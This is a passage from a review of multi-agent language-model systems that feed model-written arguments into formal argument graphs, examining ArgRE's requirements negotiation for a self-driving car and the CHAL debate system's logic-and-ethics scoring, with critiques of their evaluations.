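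The logic solver can confirm that two duties conflict, but in this set-up it treats both as absolute and cannot represent one as outweighing the other. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues point to Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks as an account of the ordering that often decides such dilemmas.

### Putting model-written arguments into a graph

Some researchers let language models write the arguments but use a formal graph to decide which ones to accept. *ArgRE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for software requirements, statements of what a program must do. Its agents have different priorities: safety, speed, energy use, security and privacy, and responsibility, which covers ethics and legal compliance. Their conflicts resemble ethical ones in form, but most are about engineering.

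The system works as follows.

1. Each agent reads a description of the project and proposes requirements from its own point of view.
2. The system looks for pairs of requirements on similar subjects, and a language model decides whether they conflict.
3. The agents behind a conflict negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds, in which they propose, criticise and revise.
4. A language model turns the record of the negotiation into a list of arguments.
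5. Fixed rules add the attacks. A criticism attacks the proposal it rejects, while a revision attacks both the version it replaces and the criticism it answers.
6. A program calculates the grounded or preferred extension. The accepted proposals and revisions become requirements, each with a record of the objections it survived.

The system then arranges the requirements into a hierarchy of goals and checks them against the relevant standards.

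In the paper's main example, a self-driving car has to combine data from its sensors. The safety agent requests up to 500 milliseconds for thorough checking, but the car must plan its next move every 30 milliseconds.

| Argument | Agent | Content | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Safety | Allow 500 ms | None |
| A2 | Efficiency | 500 ms is too slow, so the limit must be 30 ms | A1 |
| A3 | Safety | Use a 30 ms check in 95% of cases and a 500 ms check for anomalies | A1, A2 |
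| A4 | Efficiency | The slow check must run separately, the fast one must succeed 99% of the time, and there must be a fallback | A3 |
| A5 | Safety | A revised design that meets these conditions | A3, A4 |
| A6 | Efficiency | Accept the revised design | A2 |

Nothing attacks A5 or A6, so the grounded extension contains both. They defeat A2, A3 and A4, including both attackers of A1. This reinstates A1, so the full extension is {A1, A5, A6}. The system has therefore accepted both the original 500-millisecond proposal (A1) and the design that replaced it. Cheng and colleagues explain that a later step merges the two and keeps A1 only as a record of where the requirement came from.

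The rule for revisions causes this error. A5 attacks A3, the version immediately before it, but not A1, the first version, so defeating A3 revives A1. If each revision attacked every earlier version, the extension would be {A5, A6}. In an ethical dispute, the current rule could revive a harmful first proposal that both sides had abandoned.

The result also depends heavily on one attack, from A6 on A2, which does not follow from the fixed rules and has to be detected by a language model. Without it, A5 defends A2 against A3, A2 defeats A1, and the extension becomes {A2, A5, A6}. The system can also use a model to find attacks between separate negotiations, but only if the model is at least 85% confident. No model-detected attacks met this threshold in the main tests. Lowering it to 50% added as many as 18 attacks in the driving case, so the threshold can change the graph considerably.

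### What the graph added to ArgRE

Cheng and colleagues tested ArgRE on five projects, including the car, a cash machine and a library system. The graphs averaged about 20 arguments and nine attacks, somewhat more than in the hand-built ethical cases. The most useful comparison is with a version that had the same agents and negotiations but no graph, and merged the agents' requirements by fixed priorities, though nobody compared ArgRE with a vote.

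| Measure | With the graph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| How well the record justified each decision, from 1 to 5 | 4.32 | 3.07 |
| Clauses of the relevant standards that the requirements satisfied | 84.7% | 98.2% |
| Average running time | 140 seconds | 55 seconds |

The higher score for justification is less impressive than it looks. Three raters scored 21 requirements that appeared in both versions. For one version they saw the graph and a summary of the objections, and for the other only the final list of requirements, which naturally scores lower for justification because it gives no reasons. A fairer comparison would have given the raters a plain summary of the same negotiation without a graph. The raters also agreed only modestly, and the system could reconstruct a complete history for just 41% of accepted requirements.

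The drop in compliance matters more in practice, although it was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of it to the graph's stricter standard. A clause counted as unmet if the graph rejected the intermediate proposal that satisfied it and a later revision did not repeat the point. Losing such details could be serious if the clause protected somebody with no agent in the negotiation.

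A more basic limitation is that the graph does not show whether a revision answers a criticism. Under the fixed rules, the last argument in an exchange has no attackers, so the system accepts it. Negotiations usually stopped because they reached the three-round limit, so the last argument may have gone unattacked only because the critic had run out of turns.

Cycles of attacks could not arise in the main tests, so the grounded and preferred rules always gave the same result. When the researchers added a round in which agents from different negotiations could criticise each other's results, some arguments attacked one another. The requirements then satisfied 78.3% of clauses under the grounded rule, which left these conflicts for people to resolve, and 86.2% under the preferred rule, which resolved them using the agents' priorities.

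### Scoring logic and ethics in a debate

Giovannelli and Kent designed CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), a debate system for defeasible questions, where any answer could in principle be defeated by a better argument. Each agent argues from an assigned theory of knowledge. For example, an empiricist requires evidence from the senses or experiments, while a supernaturalist also accepts faith as a source of knowledge.

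An agent's beliefs form a graph in which definitions, assumptions and evidence support claims, and the claims support a thesis. Every part has a strength between 0 and 1 and cannot be stronger than the weakest part it depends on. With the default settings, the strength of a thesis with *n* claims is:

average strength of the claims × *n*/(*n* + 1).

One claim that is certainly true gives a thesis a strength of only 0.5, while nine claims with a strength of 0.6 give it 0.54. The formula is meant to reward broad support, but an agent can also strengthen its thesis by adding mediocre claims.

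In each round, the agents challenge parts of each other's graphs and reply to the challenges. A separate model, the adjudicator, then scores both sides for logic and for ethics. The ethics score depends on which system the user has chosen: utilitarianism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics, care ethics or a mixture of rules and consequences. Each side's total is:

weight of logic × logic score + weight of ethics × ethics score.

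The two weights add up to 1. A side wins the exchange if its total is higher by at least a set margin. Otherwise, the exchange is unresolved. An agent whose defence fails must weaken part of its beliefs, while one whose defence succeeds may strengthen them.

The choice of weights can change who wins. Suppose, as an invented example, that the challenger scores 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, the defender scores 0.5 and 0.7, and the margin is 0.1. The challenger wins by 0.8 to 0.5 if only logic counts, and the defender wins by 0.7 to 0.4 if only ethics counts. With equal weights, both score 0.6 and the exchange is unresolved.

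Giovannelli and Kent found the same kind of reversal in practice. An empiricist and a supernaturalist debated whether free will exists, in ten five-round debates for each setting. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator judged only by logic or gave weight to both logic and duty-based ethics. The supernaturalist did better with similar arguments when the adjudicator judged only by duty-based ethics.

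The sceptic's objection to value orderings applies here too, because whoever chooses the adjudicator's weights can choose the winner. CHAL at least makes that choice visible, whereas a language model judging a free debate applies whatever values it absorbed in training. On a question like free will, an ethics score may also reward wishful thinking, because a belief can be morally attractive and still be false. The score makes more sense for another of the paper's topics, whether it is ethical to genetically modify future generations, but CHAL ran only one debate on it.

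In a further test, the researchers added a third agent that treated first-person experience as a source of knowledge. The two original agents' final beliefs then varied less from one debate to the next. Giovannelli and Kent think the wider range of challenges refined these beliefs. The agents could also have converged in the way Keshmirian and colleagues observed, since beliefs can settle reliably on a poor answer.

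CHAL's tests compare versions of CHAL only with each other, not with free debate or voting. Giovannelli and Kent point out that no existing benchmark covers this kind of argument. Researchers can't count correct answers when a question has no agreed answer, but they could still compare the methods by putting the same questions to the same models in CHAL, in a free debate and in a vote, then asking people on each side whether the result dealt with their strongest objection.
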